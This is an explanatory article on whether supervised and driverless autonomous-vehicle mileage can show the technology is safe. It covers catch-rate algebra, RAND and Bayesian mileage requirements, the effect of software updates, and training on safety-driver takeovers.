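# Safety-driver miles and driverless miles as evidence that autonomous vehicles are ready

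## What a safety driver does and what the two kinds of mile record

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck that software can drive. Developers test these vehicles on public roads with a person aboard who can take over, and a few companies now run them as taxis with nobody at the wheel. They publish mileage from both. In a supervised mile, the automated system drives while a safety driver or an attentive owner can intervene. In a driverless mile, it drives with no human driver or safety monitor in the vehicle. People cite both figures, sometimes added together, to argue that the technology is ready, although the two are evidence of different things.

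Suppose a car is driving itself along a city street and begins to drift towards a cyclist on its right. The safety driver behind the wheel sees the gap closing, brakes and steers left, and the car misses the cyclist. The developer then has a log entry with the time and place at which the driver took over, and sensor recordings from before and after. Because there was no crash, the developer adds the mile to its total as crash-free.

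Without a safety driver, the software may still correct the drift in time, and the log then shows an ordinary mile, perhaps with a sharp swerve. Or the car may hit the cyclist, and the developer then has a crash with an impact speed and an injury, which in the United States it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The same software fault can therefore leave a crash-free mile in the supervised record and an injury in the driverless one. The supervised record can also overstate the danger. Perhaps the software was about to correct itself when the safety driver braked, and the log now contains a warning of a crash that would not have happened.

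Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has published both kinds of record for the same streets. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. It lists 18 actual contacts, one of them a collision in driverless operation. It also lists 29 contacts from counterfactual simulation, a computer reconstruction of what would have happened if the safety driver had not intervened.

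The two lists contain different kinds of collision. Of the 18 actual contacts, 14 were rear-end collisions, all with another vehicle running into the Waymo. Of the 29 simulated contacts, only two were rear-end collisions; 14 were angled collisions, typically with one vehicle turning across or into the path of another, and nine were sideswipes. Neither list includes a Waymo striking a cyclist or pedestrian. A plausible explanation is that a safety driver can do little about being hit from behind while stopped but a good deal about a car cutting across in front. If so, a supervised record underrepresents the kinds of crash that a person at the wheel is good at preventing. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

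### Who is watching, and from where

A safety driver sits in the vehicle, watches the automated system, and takes over or stops the car when needed. Schwall and colleagues explain that Waymo's safety drivers monitor the system and stay ready to take control if a conflict develops, but do not navigate, plan a path or work the controls in normal driving.

Automated driving systems differ by design in how much they depend on such a person. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into numbered levels. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a person must supervise it constantly and remains the driver. A Level 4 system performs the whole driving task, including dealing with problems that arise, without needing anyone to respond to a request to intervene. It does this only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds and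 weather its developer designed it for. In 2020, Waymo's domain for driverless cars around Phoenix included day and night driving but not heavy rain or dust storms. It covered only roads with speed limits up to 45 miles an hour, so miles driven there are not evidence of how the cars would perform on freeways.

Whether a mile is supervised or driverless depends on who is in the car, whatever the system's level. A Level 4 system with a safety driver aboard still produces supervised miles, and a Level 2 system produces only supervised miles. The largest source of supervised miles is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which customers use in their own cars, so the supervisor is the owner rather than a trained employee. Tesla also has a test fleet with its own staff, but it relies mainly on customers to refine the software, according to Tesla North's *Tesla's Robotaxis Have Never Had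 an Accident* (2026).

A disengagement is any switch from automated to human control, such as when the safety driver takes over. Some official definitions are narrower. California's covers only certain disengagements related to safety, while Schwall and colleagues count them all. The difference is large, because most disengagements have nothing to do with an impending crash. Schwall and colleagues describe a case in which the car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, and the safety driver, who can see that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over to keep up speed. Their simulations found no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. If that share refers to the same 6.1 million miles, the 29 simulated contacts imply more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one about every 210 miles.

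A safety monitor is a variant of the safety driver who sits in the passenger seat and has fewer controls. Tesla used safety monitors when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* describes a person in the front seat with access to some of the vehicle's controls, and adds that Tesla later moved these people into a chase car. Rides with a monitor in the car were not driverless in the sense used here, although S&P Global's headline, *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*, called the service driverless. Miles driven with a chase car are harder to classify. They are driverless by definition because nobody is in the robotaxi, but an employee is following a few car lengths behind.

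Remote assistance, in the broad sense, is any help given from a distance to a vehicle with no driver, from advice to direct control. SAE's standard uses the term only for advice and calls direct control remote driving. At Waymo, as *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes it, remote staff advise the software by giving it information and direction, and the software still does all of the driving. Waymo calls its driverless miles "rider-only" even when the car is empty, and *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) specifies that there is no human driver either in the vehicle or at a remote location.

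Tesla's robotaxis have sometimes had a remote driver. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the analyst Brad Munchen, writing as Motorhead (2026), reviewed the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA and found five in which a remote Tesla employee was driving the car when it crashed. In at least four, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself beforehand. Tesla nonetheless reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Munchen found no such case among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Five crashes are few, but they show a gap in the definition of driverless miles, which includes miles an empty car covers while a person, rather than the software, steers it from an office.

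### Pooled totals and present scale

Companies tend to report "self-driving" or "autonomous" miles, terms that often cover both driverless miles and miles with a safety driver aboard. Waymo's figures from 2020 are the clearest example because the company published the breakdown. Through September of that year, it had driven over 20 million "self-driving" miles on public roads in more than 25 cities. Webb and colleagues state that this total includes miles with a trained operator aboard, and that 74,000 of the miles were driverless, or roughly one in 270.

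Waymo began testing in 2009 and entered each new area in stages. People first drove by hand, then supervised the software as it drove, and the company removed the safety driver only once it judged the system ready. Supervised miles accumulate for years before the first driverless mile. Even in early 2020, when Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, only 5 to 10% of them were driverless.

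The vocabulary has since changed. The "270 million autonomous miles" that Waymo (2026) reported in September include only driverless miles. Waymo's 2020 "self-driving" miles and 2026 "autonomous" miles are therefore different measures, and a chart that combined them would be meaningless.

Waymo counts 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, about a third of them in Phoenix. It was adding 3.90 million a week in the second quarter (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Tesla's supervised total had passed 10 billion miles by 4 May 2026, according to the Chinese car site 新浪汽车 (2026, *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑*), and in late April it was growing by about 29 million miles a day. At that pace, Tesla's customers cover Waymo's entire driverless total in under ten days. Tesla gave its own driverless total as 380,000 miles on 22 July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla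 touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and as over one million on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Motorhead puts it at nearly two million by the end of September.

On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million "autonomous miles". Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that it was not clear whether the figure included supervised operation, or testing before paid rides began. The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026), attributed the same total to Tesla but used a term that literally means driving with nobody. Tesla has many supervised miles that the total could include, because its robotaxis ran with safety monitors in Austin for months and in September still carried them in the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's permit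 rules require them.

The 10 million miles could be all or partly driverless, and only Tesla can say which. If all were driverless, the fleet would have needed to average about 900,000 a week to get from two million at the end of September to 10 million by 2 December. Its best week up to late October, by Lambert's account, was 558,000. But its Austin mileage had just risen by 30% in a week, and a few more weeks of growth near that rate would have been enough to reach 10 million.

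### Four claims that mileage is meant to support

Which miles a total includes matters more because people use these totals to argue for at least four separate claims, and it is easy to shift from one claim to another without noticing.

The most modest claim is that testing is safe while a person watches. Supervised miles are direct evidence for this, because their crash record shows how the software and the person perform together. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of studies on its supervised system, for example, reports more than 793,000 miles of testing by Tesla's engineering fleet in eight European countries, with no collisions due to the system's performance. That wording does not rule out collisions that Tesla attributed to other causes.

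A developer may also claim that its software seldom needs help. The direct evidence for this comes from supervised miles, because somebody has to be in the car to give the help, and the usual measure is miles per disengagement. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) described a tracker on which Tesla owners logged problems as they drove. At the time, it showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles, city and highway combined, for an FSD version released that May. That figure is now old and is little evidence about current software. A driverless car has nobody aboard to disengage the software, so the nearest equivalent would be how often the car gets remote assistance.

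The claim that the software would be safe alone is much more ambitious. Driverless miles are the direct evidence for it, at least for the software version and operational design domain in which the car drove them. But a developer needs to make this claim before it has any driverless miles, to justify removing the safety driver. At that point it can only reason from supervised miles and other tests, and it has to assume something about what would have happened each time a person stepped in. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that the company needed roughly 10 billion miles of real driving to achieve safe unsupervised driving, which is why the total that Tesla passed in May drew attention, though those miles were supervised.

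The remaining claim is that the software has so far been safer than human drivers. Supporting it requires driverless miles, a count of the crashes in them, and the crash rate of human drivers as a benchmark, ideally on the same roads and with the same definition of a crash. Waymo makes this claim when it reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark. Even billions of supervised miles cannot support it, because they would compare human drivers with software supervised by a human driver.

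## What a count of crash-free miles can prove

Suppose a test fleet with safety drivers aboard has one crash every two million miles. Nobody can work out from that crash record alone how often the same cars would crash without the drivers, and a little algebra shows why.

### Why a supervised crash rate hides the driverless one

Let *a* be the rate of would-be crashes, meaning the crashes per million miles that the software would have if nobody stepped in. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of those crashes that the safety driver prevents. The safety driver misses the rest, so the supervised record shows

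crash rate with a safety driver = *a*(1 − *c*).

The formula is an illustration made for this text. It leaves out crashes that interventions cause, such as when a safety driver brakes unnecessarily and is rear-ended. It also treats *a* and *c* as single numbers, though they vary by road and by driver.

If a fleet's software would crash 10 times per million miles on its own, and its safety drivers prevent 95% of those crashes, the fleet would have 0.5 crashes per million miles. A second fleet, whose software would crash only once per million miles but whose safety drivers prevent just half of those crashes, would have the same rate. The two developers could publish identical crash records, although the first fleet would crash ten times as often as the second without safety drivers.

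The same thing can happen within one fleet over time. Suppose the developer improves the software until *a* falls from 10 to 2, while the catch rate falls from 0.95 to 0.75. The supervised crash rate was 10 × 0.05 and is now 2 × 0.25, so it stays at 0.5 even though the software is five times better. If the catch rate had fallen to 0.7, the supervised crash rate would have risen to 0.6.

There are two reasons to expect the catch rate to fall as software improves. The first, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, is that better software most likely makes safety drivers worse at stepping in. Drivers who seldom have to act may lose track of the traffic around them, or trust the car so much that they are slow to believe they need to intervene. Only studies of real safety drivers can show how large this effect is.

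The other reason, which would apply even to a supervisor with perfect attention, is that the failures left after an improvement may be the hardest to catch. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a driving simulator, with an automatic monitor in place of the safety driver. They trained a neural network to drive, saved it at five stages of training, and ran each version on the same 2,400 trips, each of which ended when the car crashed or arrived. Then they repeated the trips with the monitor on. The monitor detected obstacles with lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, and could brake in the last two seconds before a crash.

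Their formula for the crash rate has the same form as the one above, with the catch rate called "coverage". Between the second and fifth versions, the network's own crash rate in ordinary traffic fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre, but the monitor's coverage also fell, from 0.76 to 0.57, so the crash rate of the two together rose only slightly, from 0.12 to 0.125. With twice as many other vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when both drove without the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it.

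Cars that crash every few kilometres are very different from those on public roads, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that the effect can occur. The monitor was automatic, so inattention cannot explain the drop in its coverage. Instead, the network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing. A human supervisor is more versatile than an emergency brake, so a human's coverage might drop less for this reason.

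The experiment also shows that a catch rate measured on one version of the software, perhaps by staging failures on a test track, can't be assumed to hold for later versions. When Terrosi and colleagues applied the second version's catch rate to the fifth, they underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

A supervised crash rate sets a floor on the crash rate of the software alone, because the catch rate, *c*, cannot be less than zero. How far the software's rate is above that floor depends heavily on *c*, especially when safety drivers are good. If supervised cars crash 0.5 times per million miles, a catch rate of 90% implies that the software alone would crash 5 times per million miles. A catch rate of 99% implies 50 crashes, and 99.9% implies 500. It would be hard to tell a 99% safety driver from a 99.9% one, yet the difference changes the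 estimate tenfold.

In principle, it is possible to calculate *a* without knowing the catch rate, *c*. Safety drivers make necessary interventions, the ones that prevent a crash, at a rate of *ac*. Adding the supervised crash rate, *a*(1 − *c*), gives *a*. In the example of the two fleets, the first would log 9.5 necessary interventions and 0.5 crashes per million miles, and the second would log 0.5 of each. The totals, 10 and 1, are the correct values of *a*.

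However, somebody has to pick out the necessary interventions, which were a tiny minority of Waymo's disengagements in its 2020 data. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was needed. The developer needs counterfactual simulation, or something like it, to determine whether it was.

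Salako and Muhammad consider an automatic monitor that can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a real danger, and a log that records each failure but not which kind it was. They show that an assessor's conclusions can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor makes cautious assumptions about the missing detail. A log of disengagements has a similar gap if it doesn't distinguish the necessary ones.

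### How many clean miles would be enough

Driverless miles avoid this problem because there is no safety driver to prevent crashes. Leaving remote staff aside, the crash rate on the road is *a* itself. But serious crashes are rare, so a car can go a very long way without one and still be dangerous.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles.

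The calculation needs only one assumption, though it is a strong one. Let *p* be the probability of a death in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* miles in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now suppose the car is exactly as dangerous as the average human driver. How far would it have to go before a clean record became a 5% fluke? Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

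*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 1.09 in 100 million, *n* is 275 million miles. When *p* is tiny, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Human drivers average one death per 92 million miles, so the required distance is about three times that. At the human rate, one would expect three deaths over 275 million miles, and the chance of seeing none is about 5%.

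Statisticians would say "with 95% confidence" that a car with this record is at least as safe as human drivers. They mean that a car no better than the benchmark would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The calculation does not give the probability that the car is safe, so the 95% should not be read that way.

A car that is safer than human drivers can still fail to drive 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, and its chance of having none is only 22%. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. So 275 million miles is the minimum that could support the claim that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, and a developer could count on it being enough only if its car were nearly perfect.

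ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking, uses the same arithmetic. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), it sets the distance for a road test at −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour, where α is the accepted risk of passing a bad system. Setting α at 5% gives Kalra and Paddock's formula. The paper adds that if the hazardous behaviour occurs before the end of the test, the developer may not keep driving until the average looks better, because a tester who can always extend the test will pass too many bad systems. Depending on how severe the behaviour could be, the developer must modify the system and start a new test.

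Other mileage estimates differ widely, mostly because they set different requirements. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, puts the figure for matching human drivers at 30 million miles. It starts from one fatal accident per million hours of driving, which at 30 miles an hour is about three times RAND's death rate. It also requires only the average distance between fatal accidents, while RAND requires three times the average. Those two differences account for the whole gap between the paper's figure and RAND's. A car no better than the paper's benchmark would have a 37% chance of covering 30 million miles without a fatal accident, so the figure is better read as a bare minimum, which is how the paper presents it.

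However, they do not think matching human drivers is enough. They assume society will demand machines a thousand times safer, which raises the required mileage in proportion, to 30 billion miles.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also object that the formula counts every mile equally. A developer could raise its total on empty roads, where little can go wrong, but those miles would be almost no evidence of how the car handles a crowded junction. This is a fair criticism of any mileage total, supervised or driverless. The only remedy is to choose routes that resemble the intended use and check that the difficult situations occurred.

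Kalra and Paddock called it impossible to drive such distances before releasing the cars to the public. They calculated that a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. In December 2025, Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* still cited their RAND study as a reason to look for other measures of safety. But the fleets have grown. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo covers 275 million driverless miles in about 16 months, and its total through June was almost exactly 275 million. Distance alone therefore no longer puts RAND's test out of reach for a company that is already operating, though a company that has yet to remove its safety drivers faces the same difficulty as in 2016. Waymo's total doesn't show that it has passed the test, which also allows no deaths and assumes that the car never changes.

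### Proving that the car is better than human drivers

A clean record is the kind of evidence that takes the fewest miles to collect. Once deaths occur, as they eventually will in any large fleet, the developer has to estimate a death rate from a small count, which makes the estimate imprecise. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

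Demonstrating an improvement takes a similar number of miles. If the car really is 20% safer than human drivers, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles. Over that distance, we would expect about 124 deaths at the human rate and 99 at the car's rate. A count of 99 can easily be ten higher or lower by chance, so a gap of 25 is just about large enough to trust.

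The mileage required depends heavily on how much safer the car is than human drivers. If it is a fraction *A* safer, the mileage is proportional to (1 − *A*)/*A*². Reducing the improvement from 20% to 5% multiplies the requirement by 19, to 215 billion miles, which would take RAND's hypothetical fleet nearly 10,000 years. A much larger improvement can be demonstrated far sooner.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
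|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if the car is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All of these figures come from Kalra and Paddock and are for 95% confidence. The last row is also based on an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

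Measuring the rate of injuries or minor crashes takes far fewer miles than measuring the rate of deaths, because they happen more often. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so each mileage requirement is about 70 times smaller. A developer can therefore have good evidence about injuries long before it has any about deaths. A low rate of minor crashes is encouraging, but a developer that infers a low death rate from it is assuming that software crashes have the same mix of severity as human ones. Software might avoid nearly all low-speed bumps and still, very occasionally, fail to see a pedestrian while driving at 45 miles an hour.

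The benchmark for common events is also less reliable, because police reports cover most deaths but miss many smaller crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, which would raise the human rates from 77 to 103 and from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. A company that logs every minor crash would therefore look worse than it is when measured against the reported rate. The human rate also changes over time. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and much of the fall since then came from better vehicle design. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, and they acknowledge that allowing for its uncertainty would increase all the required mileages.

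None of these calculations apply to supervised miles, although Tesla's customers could drive 11 billion of them in little more than a year at their late April 2026 pace. Tesla would be estimating *a*(1 − *c*), the rate of fatal errors that customers fail to catch. If customers catch 90% of the fatal errors, 275 million supervised miles without a death would show only that the software alone is at most ten times as deadly as a human driver.

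### Starting from what the developer already knows

RAND's method treats the car as if the assessor knew only how far it had gone. Developers have design reviews, simulations and track tests before a car drives its first public mile. One of the researchers behind an alternative method made this criticism of the RAND study in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. The researcher thinks the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to what the developer could already claim.

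Bayesian statistics is the usual tool for combining earlier knowledge with new data. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible death rates, and each clean mile shifts probability away from the high rates. Unlike RAND's method, this produces a probability that the car is safe. But hardly anyone can honestly state a probability for every possible death rate, so statisticians often pick a convenient curve as the prior. That choice can determine the result when the data contain no deaths, though it would hardly matter if they contained millions.

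*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) and a longer 2020 paper by Zhao, Salako and colleagues proposed conservative Bayesian inference as a solution. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers". Many priors are consistent with that belief, so the method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test and reports that confidence.

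In the example, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability on the car being exactly a hundred times safer than a human driver, and the remaining 10% on a death rate just above the human one. Doubt placed there weakens the conclusion most. A much more dangerous car would soon kill somebody, but a car slightly worse than a human driver can pass a long test even though it makes the claim false.

With only two possibilities left, a 90% belief that the car is the good one means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The clean miles therefore have to raise the odds by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1. The good car would almost certainly pass the test, while the bad car's chance of getting through *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*pn*), where *p* is again the human death rate. That chance has to fall to about 1/2.1, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

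If the assessor is only 10% confident beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer, the odds start at 1 to 9, the miles have to raise them 171-fold, and the requirement is 476 million miles. At 50% prior confidence, the formula gives 273 million, almost identical to RAND's number. At 95%, it gives zero, because the assessor already has the confidence that the test is supposed to provide.

The developer therefore needs fewer test miles but more evidence from elsewhere. In the 69-million-mile case, most of the confidence comes from work done before the test, so the conclusion depends on whether that work justified being 90% sure that the car is a hundred times better than human drivers. That is a very bold starting point for a new kind of driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem, separate from the neural networks, that engineers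 can verify by conventional means. They would also look at how often similar systems with similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Most of today's cars have little such history to draw on, and Zhao and colleagues concede that how to support priors this strong needs more research.

A strong prior also makes the required mileage more sensitive to a single death. RAND's approach requires 275 million miles with no deaths, or about 435 million if the test allows one. With the same 90% prior, one death raises the requirement under Zhao and colleagues' formula from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the formula assumes the worst case that the prior allows. A car "at least a hundred times safer" might be nearly perfect and almost never kill anyone, so a death counts very heavily against the possibility that the car is that safe. An assessor who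 could justify a more detailed prior might avoid some of this increase.

Further work by the same group suggests that the prior matters even more than these examples imply. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) dropped the assumption that trials are independent. They found that if an assessor's confidence is below a certain level before testing begins, testing is futile, because even favourable results eventually reduce that confidence. In some scenarios, a record with no failures supports less confidence than one with a few. One possible reason is that a perfect record raises the suspicion that the trials were all alike, and a thousand trips on the same sunny route provide less evidence than a thousand independent tests.

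### What a software update does to the count

Every calculation so far assumes that *p* is the same for every mile. Developers constantly break this assumption by updating the software, retraining the networks and moving into new cities. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) observes that, for these reasons, the failure rate may not be constant and miles may not be independent.

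Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that the count must restart from zero if even one line of the planning code changes, because the change might have introduced a new failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is nearly as strict, requiring test miles to come from the version of the software that the claim covers, and some road testing for every new version. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-critical electronics and software, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions.

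Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, find it too severe to discard all earlier miles whenever the software changes. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old miles are still relevant, only a little less so. It is hard to say how much less. Salako and colleagues are surely right that throwing away a hundred million miles over a changed line of code wastes information. But a company that adds up its miles across dozens of versions assumes that every update was harmless.

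Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles a car must drive without a death after an update before its developer can again claim that it matches human drivers. In their example, the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support that claim. The number of additional miles the new version needs depends on how sure the assessor is that the update did not make the car less safe.

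- If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further miles.
- At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million.
- At 80%, it needs about 170 million.

The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city and the assessor is judging whether the roads there are more dangerous. One percentage point of doubt requires 19 million miles of driving, which is a lot for any company but the largest.

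The last number is higher than the 69 million miles the original version needed when it was brand new because the assessor starts with a weaker belief about the update. The assessor was 90% sure that the original was a hundred times safer than human drivers, but has claimed only that the update is probably no worse than the original. An assessor who could directly defend the 90% belief for the update would do better to start with that belief.

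In the same model, clean miles driven by the old version at first raise confidence in the new version, but beyond some point more of them lower it. If the old version has driven ten billion miles without a death, it must be superb. But the assessor has allowed a 20% chance that the new version is worse, with no limit on how much worse. With every clean mile the old version drove, the assessor must therefore give more weight to the possibility that it was nearly perfect and the update ruined it.

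*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this oddity with a stronger assumption, called unconditional improvement. The assessor must be, say, 99% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one turns out to be. More crash-free miles on the old version then always help, but the guaranteed confidence in the new version, before it has driven at all, cannot exceed the assessor's confidence that the update did no harm. An enormous crash-free record could in theory justify skipping the road test if that confidence is 99%, but no record could if it is only 80%.

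The case therefore depends on the argument about the update, which is much easier to make for some updates than for others. Adding an independent emergency brake to an otherwise unchanged car should make it fail in fewer situations. Removing a known defect is nearly as easy to argue for, though a fix sometimes introduces a new fault. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a change meant to improve performance need not improve safety, and their result does not cover such changes. Retraining a neural network seems closer to that case, because the network's behaviour may shift in situations that nobody meant to change.

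Salako and colleagues describe a comparable argument for a change of environment. Suppose a car moves from one city to another where each type of situation is as likely to make it fail as before, but the difficult types are less common. The car should then do no worse in the second city, and its miles in the first count in its favour. This would support a move from a busy city centre to quieter streets of the same kind, but not the reverse.

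Zhao and colleagues mention that a well-verified safety subsystem might hold the overall failure rate steady while the rest of the software changes, which could be a reason to keep using a constant rate as a first approximation. The simulator experiment by Terrosi and colleagues is evidence against this, because the monitor became less effective as the network improved, even though the monitor itself never changed.

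A developer whose results have improved over many versions can reasonably plan on the next version being better again, but Zhao and colleagues reject such forecasts as a basis for safety decisions. Individual updates can make the system worse even while the long-term trend improves, and only the latest version matters for safety today. A forecast fitted to the old trend will not reflect a bad update until the next failure arrives sooner than expected. Developers can limit the damage by putting few cars on the road at first and adding more as safe miles accumulate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) sets out this approach mathematically.

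How much a software update sets back testing also depends on what the developer is trying to show. At Waymo's pace in spring 2026, a version that ran on the entire fleet for four weeks would cover about 16 million miles. That is four times the distance RAND's formula requires for a test with no injuries, and ten times the distance for one with no reported crashes. A developer can therefore gather enough evidence about common crashes even with frequent updates. A test for deaths would require one version to run on the entire fleet for 16 months without one, so in practice any evidence about deaths will combine miles from many versions.

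## Supervised driving as training data and as a search for failures

The main purpose of supervised driving is to improve the software, although the resulting updates complicate every mileage count. A developer sends cars out with safety drivers to find situations the software handles badly, then uses the recordings to build a better version. Developers often learn very little from a mile of this driving, and a mile is only as useful for this purpose as what they learn from it.

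### From a takeover to a new release

When a safety driver steers a car away from a cyclist it was drifting towards, as in the earlier example, the developer can use that moment to improve the software. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how to do this. The study used production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai whose software is "end-to-end", meaning that a single neural network takes in camera and lidar data and produces a planned path.

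As a first step, whenever a driver took over, the car saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after, including the sensor data, the paths the software had planned and what the driver did.

Researchers then select which recordings to use. Ren and colleagues removed faulty ones and kept 11,162, or about 186 hours. Around a third involved navigation, such as missing a turn, another third involved lane changes, and 22% involved avoiding obstacles. Some methods also filter by cause. *DRARL* (2025) discards a takeover unless another road user's movements could explain it.

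The software then needs an example of what it should have done. The simplest approach is to train the network to imitate what the safety driver did. But drivers often take over late, and sometimes needlessly. If the driver swerved around the cyclist at the last moment, the network will learn to do the same.

Ren and colleagues therefore generated alternative paths by moving the human's correction between half a second and two and a half seconds earlier, and by varying the paths the software had planned. A second network, trained on both takeovers and normal driving, scored these alternatives. If one scored clearly higher than the recorded path in the six seconds before a takeover, it became the new training target, which happened about a third of the time. In *TakeAD* (2025), also a two-stage method, the software first imitates an expert's takeovers and then learns to prefer the expert's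 behaviour to its own.

After retraining the part of the network that plans the path, Ren and colleagues tested it on difficult scenes from takeovers they had kept out of the training data. They rebuilt each scene in three dimensions and generated the sensor data for wherever the new version drove, because the original recordings would not match the view from a car that braked earlier. The original software got through 70.9% of the scenes, the version that simply imitated drivers 75.3%, and the version with improved targets 81.6%. In one scene, the original hit a pedestrian because it braked too gently, while the final version braked earlier and harder and stopped in time. The other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the tests cannot show how people would have reacted to it.

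The last step is to release the updated software. Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it repeats its readiness analysis before any safety-relevant software update. The search for failures starts again once the new version is on the road.

### Why an intervention is worth more than an uneventful mile

Good drivers rarely get into trouble, so software trained only on their driving has few examples of a car in trouble. On the road, the software's small errors take the car into positions that the training data did not cover, where it is likely to make larger errors. A recording of a safety driver taking over contains one of these positions and a way out of it. In an uneventful mile, the software's plan was probably close to what a human would have done, so there is little to correct.

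The results from Ren and colleagues fit this explanation, since fewer than 200 hours of recordings made a large difference. But they did not retrain the software on the same amount of ordinary driving, so the experiment does not measure how much more useful takeovers are than ordinary driving. It does show that the way takeovers are used in training matters. More than half of the improvement came from changing the training targets instead of copying the drivers, and plain copying made the software slightly worse at handling cars that cut in.

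Experiments that vary which recordings go into training give more direct evidence. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a 2024 study found that adding rare scenarios improved driving more than adding randomly chosen ones. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided recordings into ten-second clips and grouped them, for example by city. They estimated how quickly the benefit of each group would run out, and always took the next clip from the group with the most remaining benefit. This method used 42% fewer clips and matched the performance of training on all the data.

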